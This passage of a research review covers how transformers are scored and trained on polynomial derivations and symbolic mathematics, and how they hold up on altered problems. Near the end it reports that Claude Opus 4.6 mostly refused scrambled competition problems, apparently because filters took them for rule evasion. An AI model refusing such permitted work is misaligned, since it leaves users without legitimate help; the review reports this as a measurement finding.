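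The two methods can give different full-proof accuracies if the scorer accepts symbolically equivalent lines. Suppose the model writes 3x × 2 + 5x × 4, with the terms in an unusual order. The scorer accepts this line, and teacher forcing then supplies the usual order for the next step. If the model instead continues from its own line, it might fail because that order never appeared in training, and teacher forcing would then give the higher score.

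Teacher forcing can also give the lower score. A model might jump from the second line of the derivation to 20x + 6x and then to 26x, and the scorer would accept both steps. Teacher forcing would also test the model on 5x × 4 + 3x × 2, which it never reaches by itself and might get wrong. The lower bound therefore need not hold if the scoring used equivalence alone. The two scores differ most for the program that copies its input. It passes every step with teacher forcing, but left to itself it would keep repeating the starting polynomial and never reach the normal form.

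### Measuring how sure the model is

The confidence score described earlier, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of a model's two best outputs, offers another way to score a model, by testing whether its outputs are more reliable when one has a much higher probability than the rest. Agarwal and colleagues found that correct outputs usually had very high probabilities, but when the model was wrong, its best few candidates had similar, low probabilities.

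They report the share of outputs above the threshold, the share of those that are correct (precision), and the share of correct outputs that are above the threshold (recall). For one variable and large coefficients, 75% of the outputs were above the threshold, with a precision of 99.91% and a recall of 92.97%. This means that out of every 1,000 outputs, about 750 were above the threshold, all but about one of those were correct, and about 57 correct outputs fell below it. A person could use such a score to decide which steps to check by hand.

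These figures and the full-proof accuracy come from different outputs. To get several candidates, Agarwal and colleagues used beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial outputs during generation. The best candidate was right for only 80.6% of the steps, compared with 96.25% for greedy decoding. This is surprising because beam search usually finds outputs that are at least as probable under the model as those from greedy decoding. Their poster also notes that greedy decoding does better, but does not explain why.

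The score is unreliable when several outputs are correct, as happened with dilogarithms in *Simplifying Polylogarithms with Machine Learning*. One remedy is to add the probabilities of equivalent answers before computing the score. If a model gives two equivalent correct answers a probability of 49.8% each and a wrong answer 0.4%, this raises the score from 0 to ln(99.6/0.4), or about 5.5, which is above the usual threshold of 5.

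### Text overlap and its weakness

Derivations written by language models rarely follow the reference line by line, so researchers sometimes measure how similar the two texts are. In their later paper, Meadows and colleagues tested four similarity scores from research on translation and other text generation. The best known, ROUGE and BLEU, mainly count short sequences of words or symbols that the two texts share.

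Changing a single symbol can make a line of algebra wrong while leaving most of the text unchanged. If the reference is 5x × 4 + 3x × 2, and each number, letter, operator and bracket counts as one symbol, the incorrect line 5x × 4 + 4x × 2 shares six of its eight pairs of neighboring symbols with the reference. The correct line 20x + (x + 2x) × 2 shares only one of its ten. A score based on this overlap would therefore be much higher for the incorrect line.

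Meadows and colleagues compared the scores with human marking. The models had to derive a given equation from given premises. FLAN-T5-Large, a fairly small model, was trained on the generated derivations, whereas GPT-4 and the mathematical model Llemma-7B had only five examples in the prompt. In one test, the two sides of every equation were swapped, which makes no mathematical difference.

| Model | ROUGE, original problems | Human marking, original problems | ROUGE, sides swapped | Human marking, sides swapped |
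|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5-Large | 91.2 | 98% | 87.9 | 62% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 98% | 80.9 | 92% |
| Llemma-7B | 75.7 | 70% | 73.0 | 64% |

On the original problems, FLAN-T5-Large scored well above GPT-4 on ROUGE, but human marking showed no difference. When the sides of the equations were swapped, FLAN-T5-Large kept most of its ROUGE score even though its correct derivations fell from 49 out of 50 to 31. The sample is small, but that fall is too large to dismiss. The mismatch between ROUGE and the human marking is probably due in part to style. FLAN-T5-Large had learned to write steps of the same size as the generator's, while GPT-4 skipped more than twice as many steps, which reduces the overlap with the generator's text without making a derivation wrong.

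The human marking was lenient. A derivation had to reach the goal equation, apply the operations correctly and contain no inconsistent or malformed equations. It could skip steps, repeat equations or include irrelevant ones, as long as a reader could reasonably fill in the gaps. A score of 98% under these rules is therefore a weaker result than a full-proof accuracy of 98%, which allows no skipped steps.

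Meadows and colleagues also had a program count six kinds of surface problems, including unbalanced brackets, repeated equations and equations with the same expression on both sides. The counts agreed with the human marking better than the overlap scores did, and the researchers suggest that a longer list of such problems could approximate human judgment. The evidence for this is thin, since people marked the work of only three models. None of the six checks tests whether a step is algebraically correct, so a model that made algebraic mistakes but avoided these surface problems would still score well.

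A second language model can also do the marking. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) describes a system that splits a solution into steps, shows a language model the whole solution, and asks it whether each step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone. Unlike comparison with a reference, this can handle explanations in ordinary English and unexpected methods. But the judge can make mistakes, and Nwadike and colleagues recommend treating such judgments as weaker evidence than mechanical checks where those are possible, which they always are for polynomials.

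## What transformers trained on polynomial derivations learned

In 2021, Agarwal and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, using only generated polynomials. They trained their standard network, which had four layers for processing the input and four for generating the output, on between 2.3 and 6.3 million derivation steps. The results show what a small network can learn from derivations alone. Today's language models are far larger and are trained on much other mathematics, so they may not have the same weaknesses.

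### Step by step or in one go

Agarwal and colleagues trained a separate model for each combination of sampler setting, step size and notation (prefix or infix). For each one-variable setting, the table shows the step size and notation with the highest full-proof accuracy, next to the endpoint model that used the same notation.

| Setting | Endpoint accuracy | Full-proof accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Small coefficients | 96.0% | 98.9% |
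| Medium coefficients | 95.87% | 93.6% |
| Large coefficients | 85.87% | 83.5% |
| Medium degree | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| Medium terms | 89.8% | 76.3% |
| No Backtrack | 78.87% | 79.7% |

In the tables of Agarwal and colleagues' paper, the stepwise models' full-proof accuracy was higher than the endpoint models' accuracy in only 3 of the 24 combinations with one variable and in none of the 24 with two. The widest gap was for two variables and medium terms in infix notation, where the endpoint model scored 90% and the stepwise model 64%. Yet on their conference poster, Agarwal and colleagues write that stepwise solvers "could usually outperform" the endpoint model. They may be referring to later stepwise models, which beat the endpoint models for large coefficients and No Backtrack, but these had a calculator or a better order of training, and the endpoint models had neither.

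The stepwise models, which had to get every line right, also trained on fewer problems. For large coefficients, the endpoint model trained on 6.5 million polynomials, whereas the stepwise model trained on 3.5 million steps, or about 700,000 derivations of roughly five steps each. With 1,000 test derivations, chance can easily shift a score near 83.5% by two points, so it could explain the difference in scores for large coefficients, but not the 13.5-point difference for medium terms.

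### Where the derivations went wrong

Of the 165 failed derivations for large coefficients, 155 first went wrong in a multiplication step, 7 in a factor step and 3 in the sum step. Agarwal and colleagues report that multiplication steps caused more than 80% of the errors with one variable, which is true of most settings but not all. With medium terms, where factors can contain more like terms to collect, up to a quarter of the failures began in a factor step. Multiplication accounts for only two of the five steps from P₀ to P₅ in the earlier example, so its frequency alone does not fully explain its high share of the errors.

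In a multiplication step, such as turning (5x² + x)(2x + 3) into 10x³ + 17x² + 3x, the model has to multiply four pairs of coefficients, add exponents, and combine 15x² with 2x². The error counts do not show which of these operations went wrong. Agarwal and colleagues therefore tested arithmetic separately, on numbers with four and nine digits. The models quickly reached 99% accuracy on addition but never got beyond 1% on multiplication, even after two million examples.

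This result is only loosely related to the polynomials. In the large-coefficient setting, the factors have coefficients of at most 10 and the products have coefficients of at most 100. A model that cannot multiply four-digit numbers may still have learned small products such as 5 × 3.

### Leaving the arithmetic to a calculator

A more direct test is to take the numerical work away. In the calculator version, the model turns 3x × 4x into [3 × 4]x², and a calculator works out whatever is in the brackets. Agarwal and colleagues searched over network sizes and training settings both with and without the calculator. These are the best one-variable models from each search, with the number of failures per 1,000 derivations worked out from the published percentages:

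| Setting | Full-proof accuracy without calculator | Full-proof accuracy with calculator | Failures starting in a multiplication step, without calculator | Failures starting in a multiplication step, with calculator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large coefficients | 84.6% | 95.7% | 146 | 36 |
| No Backtrack | 82.6% | 87.2% | 160 | 111 |
| Medium degree | 90.8% | 90.5% | 83 | 87 |
| Medium terms | 79.5% | 89.5% | 165 | 78 |

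With the calculator, three-quarters of the multiplication-step failures on large coefficients disappeared, so most of them were probably numerical. The best model without it used FINER steps, though, while the best model with it used COARSE steps, so the calculator was not the only difference. For higher degrees, the calculator made no difference. One likely reason is that it handles only the coefficients. In [3 × 4]x², the model has to find the exponent 2 itself, and higher degrees mean larger exponents to add.

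Most of the remaining mistakes were still in multiplication steps. Even with a calculator, the model has to pair every term of one factor with every term of the next and keep track of the results. Multiplication was therefore hard partly because of the arithmetic and partly because of this pairing and tracking, and how much each contributed depended on the setting.

### Why long multiplication is hard to learn

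Later researchers have confirmed that ordinary training fails on long multiplication and have found several ways to overcome this. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Bai, Pres and colleagues trained transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. Accuracy stayed at about 1%, and a 12-layer network did no better than a 2-layer one.

To see where the difficulty lies, number the digits of the two factors from the right, as a₀, a₁, a₂, … and b₀, b₁, b₂, …. Long multiplication computes a sum for each column,

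sₖ = the sum of all aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k,

and adds the carry from the column before. The last digit of the total goes into the answer and the rest is the next carry. For 12 × 34, the sums are s₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, s₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10 and s₂ = 1 × 3 = 3. The middle column leaves 0 and carries 1, so the answer is 408.

The outer columns contain few products, and the networks quickly learned the digits at both ends of the answer. They never learned the fourth to seventh digits from the right. Bai and colleagues found two kinds of training that worked for the 2-layer network. In one, the training examples at first included written working, which the researchers gradually removed until only the problem and answer remained. This network reached 100% accuracy. In the other, the network was also trained to predict each column's total, and it reached 99%. Even a very small transformer can therefore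 carry out the procedure, but ordinary training does not teach it to do so.

Multiplying polynomials requires the same sums, because sₖ is also the coefficient of xᵏ in the product of two polynomials with coefficients aᵢ and bⱼ. Song and colleagues found the same pattern of errors. When a transformer multiplied two polynomials of degree 7 in one go, it got the first and last coefficients right a little less than half the time. It got the coefficient of x⁷, a sum of up to eight products, right less than 1% of the time. Polynomial multiplication has no carries between coefficients, so carries cannot be the whole explanation for this pattern.

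Carries still matter for whole numbers. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) reports how many training examples transformers need to learn 3n + 1 in different bases. In a base divisible by 3, such as 6 or 12, each carry depends only on the current digit, so one carry cannot set off a chain of others. Transformers needed fewer examples in these bases than in bases 8 and 16. For 5n + 1, bases divisible by 5 were the easy ones, and 6 and 12 became as hard as 8 and 16. The length of the numbers did not explain the differences.

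Song and colleagues solved the problem for polynomials by separating expansion from addition. One model expands the product but leaves the additions undone, writing a coefficient as −30 + 6, for example. A second model adds the numbers and writes down each running total. For polynomials of degree 7, the share of correct products rose from zero to 99.57%. The second model got none of these products right when it had to simplify the whole expanded expression at once, so writing out the additions was not enough by itself.

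An example in *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) shows the same weakness. For 983 × 43, a tiny transformer wrote all six partial products correctly (36,000, 2,700, 3,200, 240, 120 and 9) but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format left no room for running totals, and the model scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication. Writing out intermediate products also raised the success rate from 31.7% to 74.2% in Kera and colleagues' task where coefficients are remainders after division by 7.

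Even a FINER multiplication step in the 2021 derivations expands the product and adds like terms at once. These later results suggest that writing out the expansion first, for example as 10x³ + 15x² + 2x² + 3x, and collecting terms in a separate step would have prevented some of the errors.

How numbers are written can matter as much as the size of the steps. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) raised accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 1% to 89% by putting a space between the digits, without any written working. They suggest that without spaces, the network has to use the same position both to represent one digit and to predict the next. The remaining errors were almost always off by one. Two more training runs, differing only in their random starting point, reached 80% and 78%, so differences of a few points between single runs are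 weak evidence, including in the 2021 experiments.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, blames writing numbers as a single row of digits. Wei arranged the digit products aᵢbⱼ of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 parameters to update each cell from its neighbors. After training on numbers with 2 to 6 binary digits, the network made no mistakes on test numbers with up to 4,096 digits. The grid makes the task easier, since it already contains every digit product. But transformers trained on the same grid still failed on larger grids when they had to apply the update repeatedly, even though they had predicted single updates with 100% accuracy during training.

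### Practicing the parts first

Agarwal and colleagues also tried a curriculum, in which a model practices parts of a task before the whole. The model first added expressions that needed no multiplication, then multiplied two factors, then three, and finally simplified full polynomials. The training program picked examples according to how well the model had mastered each part.

In the No Backtrack setting with infix notation, the curriculum raised full-proof accuracy by 10.84 points, from 75.6% to 86.44%. The poster gives a gain of about 20 points, which matches the rise in single-step accuracy with beam search, from 72.74% to 93.68%. For large coefficients, the gain was up to 9.5 points, but the models also trained on about twice as many steps. The clearest comparison is in the No Backtrack setting with prefix notation, where one curriculum raised accuracy from 79.7% to 86.48% with slightly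 less training. The curriculum did not change the network or the task, so at least some of the original errors were due to the choice of training examples.

With medium terms, the curriculum greatly reduced accuracy, at best from 72.7% to 59.54% in infix notation and from 76.3% to 49.02% in prefix notation. This may be partly because the practice tasks had at most three factors, while this setting allows four. Shafiq and colleagues describe a later study of Gröbner bases, a harder algebra problem, in which training on gradually larger problems and using a different network design together allowed transformers to handle 13 variables instead of 5.

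### Finding the part to work on

In the marking experiment described earlier, marking lowered full-proof accuracy in every setting, by between 1.8 and 15.9 points with one variable, though few of the errors were in the marks. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the drop to length, because marking doubles the number of steps, but their error counts do not fit this explanation well. In the No Backtrack setting with COARSE steps, marking raised the number of failed derivations from 244 to 403 per 1,000, but only 8 of the 403 began with a wrong mark. Failures that began in a multiplication step rose from 228 to 355, even though the model now had a mark showing what to multiply. Lack of practice is a likelier explanation, because both models trained on just under four million steps, but half the steps in the marked derivations were only marking. The model trained on those derivations therefore practiced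 far fewer multiplications.

Finding the next step was easy in these experiments because the schedule allowed only one. Chen, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Coordinate Symbolic Tools*, studied a polynomial task in which the choice is the hard part. A language model has to write a polynomial as a sum of squares with positive weights, which proves that the polynomial is never negative. For example,

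x⁴ + 2x³y + x²y² + 2x² − 4xy + 2y² = (x² + xy)² + 2(x − y)².

SymPy can expand or factor any group of terms exactly, but the model must select which terms to group. The language model Phi-4-reasoning-plus solved 7.63% of the problems without tools and 44.73% with SymPy. After Chen and colleagues trained it on nine polynomial tasks, first with worked examples and then by trial and error, it solved 78.96% with SymPy. The training also raised its accuracy at expanding polynomials without tools from 66.23% to 98.73%. This task is the closest to the 2021 experiments. All the test problems came from the same generator as the training problems.

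### Outside the training range

Agarwal and colleagues tested their one-variable models on coefficients from other settings, with these full-proof accuracies:

| Trained on | Tested on small coefficients | Tested on medium coefficients | Tested on large coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small coefficients | 95.3% | 33.4% | 31.0% |
| Medium coefficients | 96.6% | 93.6% | 33.6% |
| Large coefficients | 95.8% | 94.4% | 83.5% |

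Models trained on larger coefficients did well on smaller ones, but the reverse was not true, and the same pattern held for degree and number of terms. The model trained on medium coefficients scored 20.8% on polynomials of higher degree and 26.1% on polynomials with more terms, while the models trained on those harder settings scored 94.8% and 92.7% on the medium-coefficient problems. Models trained on two variables also did well on one-variable problems, matching or beating the models trained on one variable in five of the six settings.

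The scores on harder problems may even be inflated, because the medium-coefficient test also contains polynomials with coefficients small enough for the small setting. These could account for much of the 33.4%.

Memorized answers cannot explain the high scores within the training range, because the final forms in the test never appeared in training. But accuracy falls by almost two-thirds when the largest coefficient in a factor rises from 5 to 8, which would not happen if the model had learned to multiply any two coefficients. One possible explanation for both results is that the model learned a general way to expand products but only a limited multiplication table. Testing a calculator model on larger coefficients than those in its training data would help check this.

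The test with more terms shows that a limited multiplication table cannot fully explain the model's errors. This test has the same limits on coefficients and degree as the medium-coefficient setting, and differs only in having more terms, factors and products. A procedure that worked for polynomials of any length would have continued to work, but accuracy fell from 93.6% to 26.1%. The model's method of expanding products therefore also depended on the sizes it had seen.

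Lee, Huh and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Algebraic Structures via Transformers with Rank-Aware Beam GRPO*, found a similar dependence on familiar numbers in a harder task, polynomial decomposition. The model receives an expanded polynomial and has to find simpler polynomials that produce it when one is substituted into another. For example, substituting x² + x for y in y² + 3y gives x⁴ + 2x³ + 4x² + 3x. The model trained on outer polynomials (y² + 3y in this example) with coefficients from −5 to 5, and solved nearly 100% of test problems in that range. It solved 5.67% of problems when those coefficients had absolute values from 6 to 10.

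In a harder version with several variables, the models got about 90% of the numbers, variables and operators right but chose between plus and minus almost at random. Agarwal and colleagues could not have found this weakness because all the coefficients in their polynomials are positive. Some of the wrong signs may not have been mistakes, though, because the sign of the inner polynomial is arbitrary. For example, substituting −x² − x into y² − 3y gives the same polynomial as the example above.

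Lee and colleagues got around the problem by keeping several candidate answers, which often differed only in their signs. For one kind of problem, the model's first answer was right 11% of the time, but at least one of 30 candidates was right 69% of the time. They then trained the models by trial and error, giving a larger reward when a correct answer ranked higher among the candidates. After this training, one model did as well with 16 candidates as it had with 30 before.

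Further training with about 2% as many examples as before raised the accuracy of the model that had failed on larger coefficients from 5.67% to over 90% on the new range. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had learned general principles rather than particular numbers. Such fast improvement suggests that the model could reuse most of what it had learned, but it still needed examples with the new numbers to do so. It needed about 30% fewer of these examples if its training had also included polynomials with some terms split up, such as −4a² − 67a² in place of −71a².

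## Testing models on altered versions of the same problem

Researchers can test a model by changing only the form of a problem. This is a narrower test than widening the range of coefficients, which creates different problems, some of them harder. A computer algebra library can rename the variables in a derivation, swap the two sides of every equation or insert a factor that equals 1, and then compute the correct answer to the new version. Someone who knows the rules should do about as well on both versions. When a model's score falls, researchers often conclude that it had learned surface patterns rather than the rules. That conclusion holds only if nothing else about the new version made it harder.

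### Four ways to alter a derivation

Meadows and colleagues altered derivations from their random generator in four ways:

| Alteration | Before | After | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed variables | E(n, x) = n + x | α(β, γ) = β + γ | Unchanged |
| Swapped sides | E(n, x) = n + x | n + x = E(n, x) | Unchanged |
| Replaced annotation | "Subtract n" gives E(n, x) − n = x | "Subtract x" gives E(n, x) − n = x | Reversed |
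| Expression turned into an equation | log(x), x, 1/x | Q(x) = log(x), x, dQ(x)/dx = 1/x | Unchanged |

The new names are Greek letters, which the generator never uses. Swapping the sides matters because the generator puts each newly defined function on the left. The third alteration uses the correct and incorrect final equations that come with every derivation. The incorrect one is the result of some other operation, so Meadows and colleagues insert the annotation for that operation, which makes the incorrect equation correct and the correct one incorrect. The last row of the table shows an expression, a variable and the expression's derivative with respect to that variable.

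### Recognizing a correct derivation

Meadows and colleagues used these alterations in two yes-or-no tasks. In the first, the model is given a derivation of two, three or four annotated equations and must classify the last one as right or wrong. In the second, it is given only two expressions and a variable, and must classify whether the second expression is the derivative of the first with respect to the variable (or its integral, in a separate version). The wrong answers are as similar to the right ones as possible. For example, the derivative of −T + sin(U) with respect to T is −1, and the wrong answer is 1.

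The generator has already chosen the steps, so both tasks are easy to mark even when a random derivation could continue in many equally good ways. But the model never writes a line or chooses an operation. In the first task, only the last equation can be wrong, so the model doesn't have to locate the error either, and guessing gives 50% accuracy.

Meadows and colleagues trained five encoders, all variants of BERT, a transformer that reads and classifies text but does not write it. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, general language models from 2022 and 2023, had no special training and saw four labeled examples in the prompt. These are the accuracies in the first task, averaged over the three lengths:

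| Model | Original | Renamed variables | Swapped sides | Replaced annotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoders (average) | 79.4% | 71.7% | 71.5% | 64.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 58.2% | 58.8% | 57.8% | 47.8% |
| GPT-4 | 77.8% | 78.0% | 75.7% | 52.2% |

Renaming and swapping each cost the encoders about 8 points and had no clear effect on GPT-4. (Each GPT-4 figure rests on 600 derivations, so a difference of two or three points may be chance.)

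Replacing the annotation lowered every model's score. On derivations with four equations, the encoders fell from 68.0% to 48.4% and GPT-4 from 68.0% to 42.0%. The replacement reverses the correct verdict on every derivation, so a model that ignored the annotation would repeat its old verdicts and fall from 68% to 32%. The smaller drops suggest that the annotation influenced the models' verdicts, but less than it should have. On derivations with two equations, where only one earlier equation could be the source of the last, the encoders lost 2 points.

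Part of GPT-4's drop may be due to its prompt. The four examples in the prompt used the same final operation as the original problem, and Meadows and colleagues kept them when they changed the problem's operation. In a trial with two-equation derivations, GPT-4's F1 score was 90 out of 100 with matching examples and 83 with random ones. Its score was 66.4 after they changed the operation. The lack of matching examples therefore doesn't explain the whole drop, although four examples of the wrong operation could be more misleading than four random ones.

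The largest drops occurred in the second task. Two encoders based on SciBERT, a version of BERT trained on scientific papers, recognized integrals with F1 scores of about 97, but scored only 15.8 and 17.0 when the expressions were turned into equations. F1 combines precision and recall for the verdict "correct", and a model that always gave this verdict would score 67. The encoder that scored 15.8 had an accuracy of 54.1%, slightly better than guessing. Together, these two figures imply that it accepted about 9% of the right answers and less than 1% of the wrong ones. It had started to reject almost everything when given a format that was missing from its training data.

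The encoders also failed on some easier problems. Those trained on four equations did slightly better with three, but their accuracy with two was only 51.8% to 59.3%. GPT-4 got 77.5% in the same comparison. In the calculus task, the encoders' average accuracy dropped from 88.8% to 59.0% when the expressions contained one variable instead of at least two.

Substitution was the hardest operation for nearly all the models. It depends on two earlier equations and leaves no characteristic symbol, such as the integral sign in an unevaluated integral. *TREAT* (2026), a study of how models recognize rewritten formulas, cites evidence that newer models that grade solutions can also change their verdicts on single steps when the solution is rewritten in an equally valid way.

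### Small changes to solved integrals

Welleck and colleagues made the same kind of test for a model that has to produce an answer, Lample and Charton's integration network. It failed this often on altered versions of problems it had already solved:

| Change to the solved problem | Failures with one answer | Failures with ten candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply by a whole number up to 100 | 16.3% | 5.8% |
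| Divide by a whole number up to 100 | 13.7% | 12.0% |
| Add eˣ | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Add ln(x) | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| Add one more solved problem | 15.0% | 14.5% |
| Add three more solved problems | 79.2% | 69.0% |

With ten candidates, the network failed on between 0.4% and 4.4% of ordinary test problems, depending on the test set. This is the right baseline for its failures on altered problems. Compared with it, adding eˣ or ln(x) did no visible harm, but dividing by a constant or adding solved problems together did.

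Tests on very simple functions suggest a reason. The network never failed on functions of the form a ln(bx), with a and b up to 100, but it failed on 28.2% of functions of the form a cos(bx). The first integral is ax(ln(bx) − 1), so the network could copy both numbers into fixed places. The second is (a/b) sin(bx), which requires a fraction. Difficult arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, though. The network correctly reduced 30/39 to 10/13 when it integrated 30 cos(39x), but it gave (1/17) sin(83x) for 17 cos(83x), even though 17/83 needs no reduction.

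Welleck and colleagues also checked whether the network had given the correct answer the highest probability but the search for the most probable output had missed it. On one set of ordinary problems, 91.6% of the failures would have remained even with a perfect search, because the network gave its wrong answer a higher probability than the correct one. On the simple functions, its wrong first answers had an average probability of more than 90%, so checking for low confidence, which helped detect mistakes in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, would often have failed here.

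A search program that mutated problems and kept the failures found many more examples. For instance, the network integrated 2x⁴² + 21 correctly but not 2x⁴² + 22. These examples prove that failures exist close to solved problems, but they don't show how common failures are, because the program searched specifically for them.

### Large language models on altered problems

The largest test of this kind for language models is by Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer (2026), in *ASyMOB*. It starts from 100 university-level problems about integrals, limits, series, differential equations and hypergeometric functions. A typical one is the limit of

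(2 tan(x/2)/x)^(3/x²)

as x approaches 0, which is e^(1/4). They alter the problems in three main ways:

- They insert letters, so that the answer to the limit becomes A e^(C/4), for example.
- They put numbers with up to ten digits in place of these letters.
- They insert factors that equal 1, such as sin²(−Fx) + cos²(Fx), which leave the answer as it was.

People chose where to put the letters to preserve the method of solution. In the integral of x²eˣ, for instance, they could change eˣ to e^(Fx), because integration by parts still works, but not x² to x^(2B), because the answer then involves the gamma function, a more advanced topic. A program generated the remaining versions. Shalyt and colleagues marked only the final answers, using SymPy and numerical checks, so the scores give no direct information about the steps.

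The first version of the test, from May 2025, had 17,092 problems, with drops of up to 70.3 percentage points. The version for the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 has 35,368 problems, and the largest drop is 60.9 points. The two versions covered mostly the same models, so the smaller drop is not a sign of progress between them. These are some of the 2026 scores, in percent, without code:

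| Solver | Original problems | Letters | Numbers | Factors equal to 1 | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 95 | 71.8 | 78.1 | 79.0 | 78.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95 | 75.9 | 72.6 | 84.7 | 78.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 78.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 | 78.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87 | 69.7 | 64.1 | 53.4 | 54.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 38.7 | 48.9 |
| GPT-4o | 40 | 34.5 | 32.3 | 9.3 | 16.8 |
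| SymPy | 100 | 56.7 | 65.2 | 21.9 | 39.2 |

More than half of all the problems contain inserted factors equal to 1, so the last column depends heavily on the one before it.

The top three models' overall scores are 82% to 83% of their scores on the original problems. The figure is about 62% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4.1, and 42% for GPT-4o. Stronger models generally lost less, but the top three did better than expected from this trend, which Shalyt and colleagues call an apparent "regime shift".

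Three models are not much evidence for a threshold, and developers also trained all three to work through a problem at length before answering. DeepSeek's models allow a closer comparison. DeepSeek-V3, a general model, scored 45.4% overall. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which builds on V3 and specializes in formal proofs, scored 46.3%, while R1 scored 78.3%. Training in formal proof made hardly any difference here, and training in long informal reasoning is a plausible reason for R1's lead.

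### Letting the models run code

Some of the models could also run Python, which gave them access to SymPy. Shalyt and colleagues told them either to use it or to work without a computer.

| Model | All problems, without code | All problems, with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.8% | 35.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 54.9% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.9% | 46.2% |
| o4-mini | 78.1% | 76.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5% | 69.5% |

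GPT-4o gained the most, and its scores with code were similar to SymPy's. It got 57.1% of the problems with letters, 61.3% of those with numbers and 15.1% of those with inserted factors, compared with 56.7%, 65.2% and 21.9% for SymPy. GPT-4o probably often just passed the problem to SymPy, in which case the scores with code measure the library more than the model.

The stronger models gained nothing from using code, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 9 points. Shalyt and colleagues note that a simple call to SymPy can't solve most of the problems these models still got wrong. Code can help more when the model first prepares the problem. For one integral, neither GPT-4o nor the algebra programs could find a solution. When the researchers told GPT-4o to simplify the integral by a substitution before using code, Mathematica solved the simplified version.

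*Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) compares working in words with two ways of using code on 1,000 school word problems with changed names and numbers. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, lost 1.3 points when it worked in words. Using code did not make it more robust, and the differences between the methods were small enough to be due to chance.

### Newer models

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. They scrambled the text in 13 ways without changing the mathematics, for example by reversing the order of the words or writing the problem in a zigzag on a grid. For almost all of these, the prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. On average, accuracy fell by 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while models with publicly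 available parameters lost up to 54%.

Claude Opus 4.6's score fell by 52%, mostly because the model refused to answer. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to get around its rules. Anyone who saw only the score might have mistaken these refusals for a failure of reasoning.

Even the strong models handled some changes better than others. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of the 2024 problems when the text ran back and forth along the rows of a grid, but 65% when it ran up and down the columns. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) also gives examples of frontier models that lost accuracy on altered olympiad problems, but these examples were selected, so they don't show how often this happens.

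This section has no comparable algebra results for the models of late 2026, and we can't judge them by the failures of a network trained in 2019 or of encoders from 2023. AI systems now solve open research problems. *Accelerating mathematical research with language models* (2025) already describes how two researchers gave GPT-5-pro five open questions in combinatorial optimization and it solved three. The older experiments are still useful as examples of how to test a model and interpret the result.

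### What else can lower the score

Shalyt and colleagues take the drops as a sign that models rely on memorized patterns. They write that their results extend the conclusion that "current LLMs are not capable of genuine logical reasoning", which came from GSM-Symbolic, a 2024 test with altered school word problems.

Their own table contains a counterexample to this inference. SymPy, which only applies rules, lost 60.8 points between the original problems and the full set, more than any of the language models. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SymPy, because the researchers had used computer algebra to validate the original problems, so it started from 100%. But it shows that a system can have the rules and still fail on an altered problem because it doesn't find the right simplification. A drop counts as evidence of pattern matching only after several other explanations are ruled out.

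The encoders in Meadows and colleagues' experiments had no Greek letters in their training derivations. Their lower scores on derivations with Greek letters could mean that they didn't treat variable names as interchangeable, or only that they had learned nothing about these symbols. Swapping the familiar letters with each other would distinguish these explanations. Researchers can also train the model briefly on the new notation. If its score recovers after a few examples, as it did for Lee and colleagues' model with larger coefficients, the model can probably reuse most of what it learned. For a language model, researchers can explain the notation in the prompt, as Golikov and colleagues did.

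Each inserted factor has to be simplified, which gives a model another chance to make a mistake. Occasional slips could therefore explain why o4-mini's score fell from 95% to about 79%. If an alteration adds three factors and the model simplifies each correctly 94% of the time, its score would fall to 95% × 0.94³, or about 79%. For GPT-4o, which fell from 40% to 9.3%, the same calculation gives a success rate of only about 61% per factor. That is hard to reconcile with another control, in which Shalyt and colleagues found that the models could simplify each of these factors on its own. GPT-4o seems to have had trouble dealing with the factors inside a larger problem.

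Length itself is easier to control. Letters and one-digit numbers add the same number of characters, but the versions with letters were harder.

The prompt in the calculus task didn't say whether to check for a derivative or an integral, so GPT-4 had to infer the operation from four examples. Given log(x), x and 1/x, the right answer is "correct" for differentiation and "incorrect" for integration. GPT-4's accuracy was 59.5% for derivatives and 64.0% for integrals. It rose to 66.5% for both when the expressions were rewritten as equations, probably because the notation dQ(x)/dx shows which operation is meant. The low original scores are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 could not differentiate. The obvious control is to repeat the test with the operation named in the prompt.

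A model may know how to solve a problem and still make a mistake with ten-digit numbers. To rule out such mistakes as the cause of lower scores, Shalyt and colleagues replaced every inserted letter with the number 1, which left the original problem with some superfluous 1s. This lengthened some expressions by only 3% to 4%, yet in some cases the score fell by half or more. Arithmetic and unfamiliar notation can't explain such drops, and the added length hardly can. They are the best evidence in the test that some of the models depended on the form of a problem.

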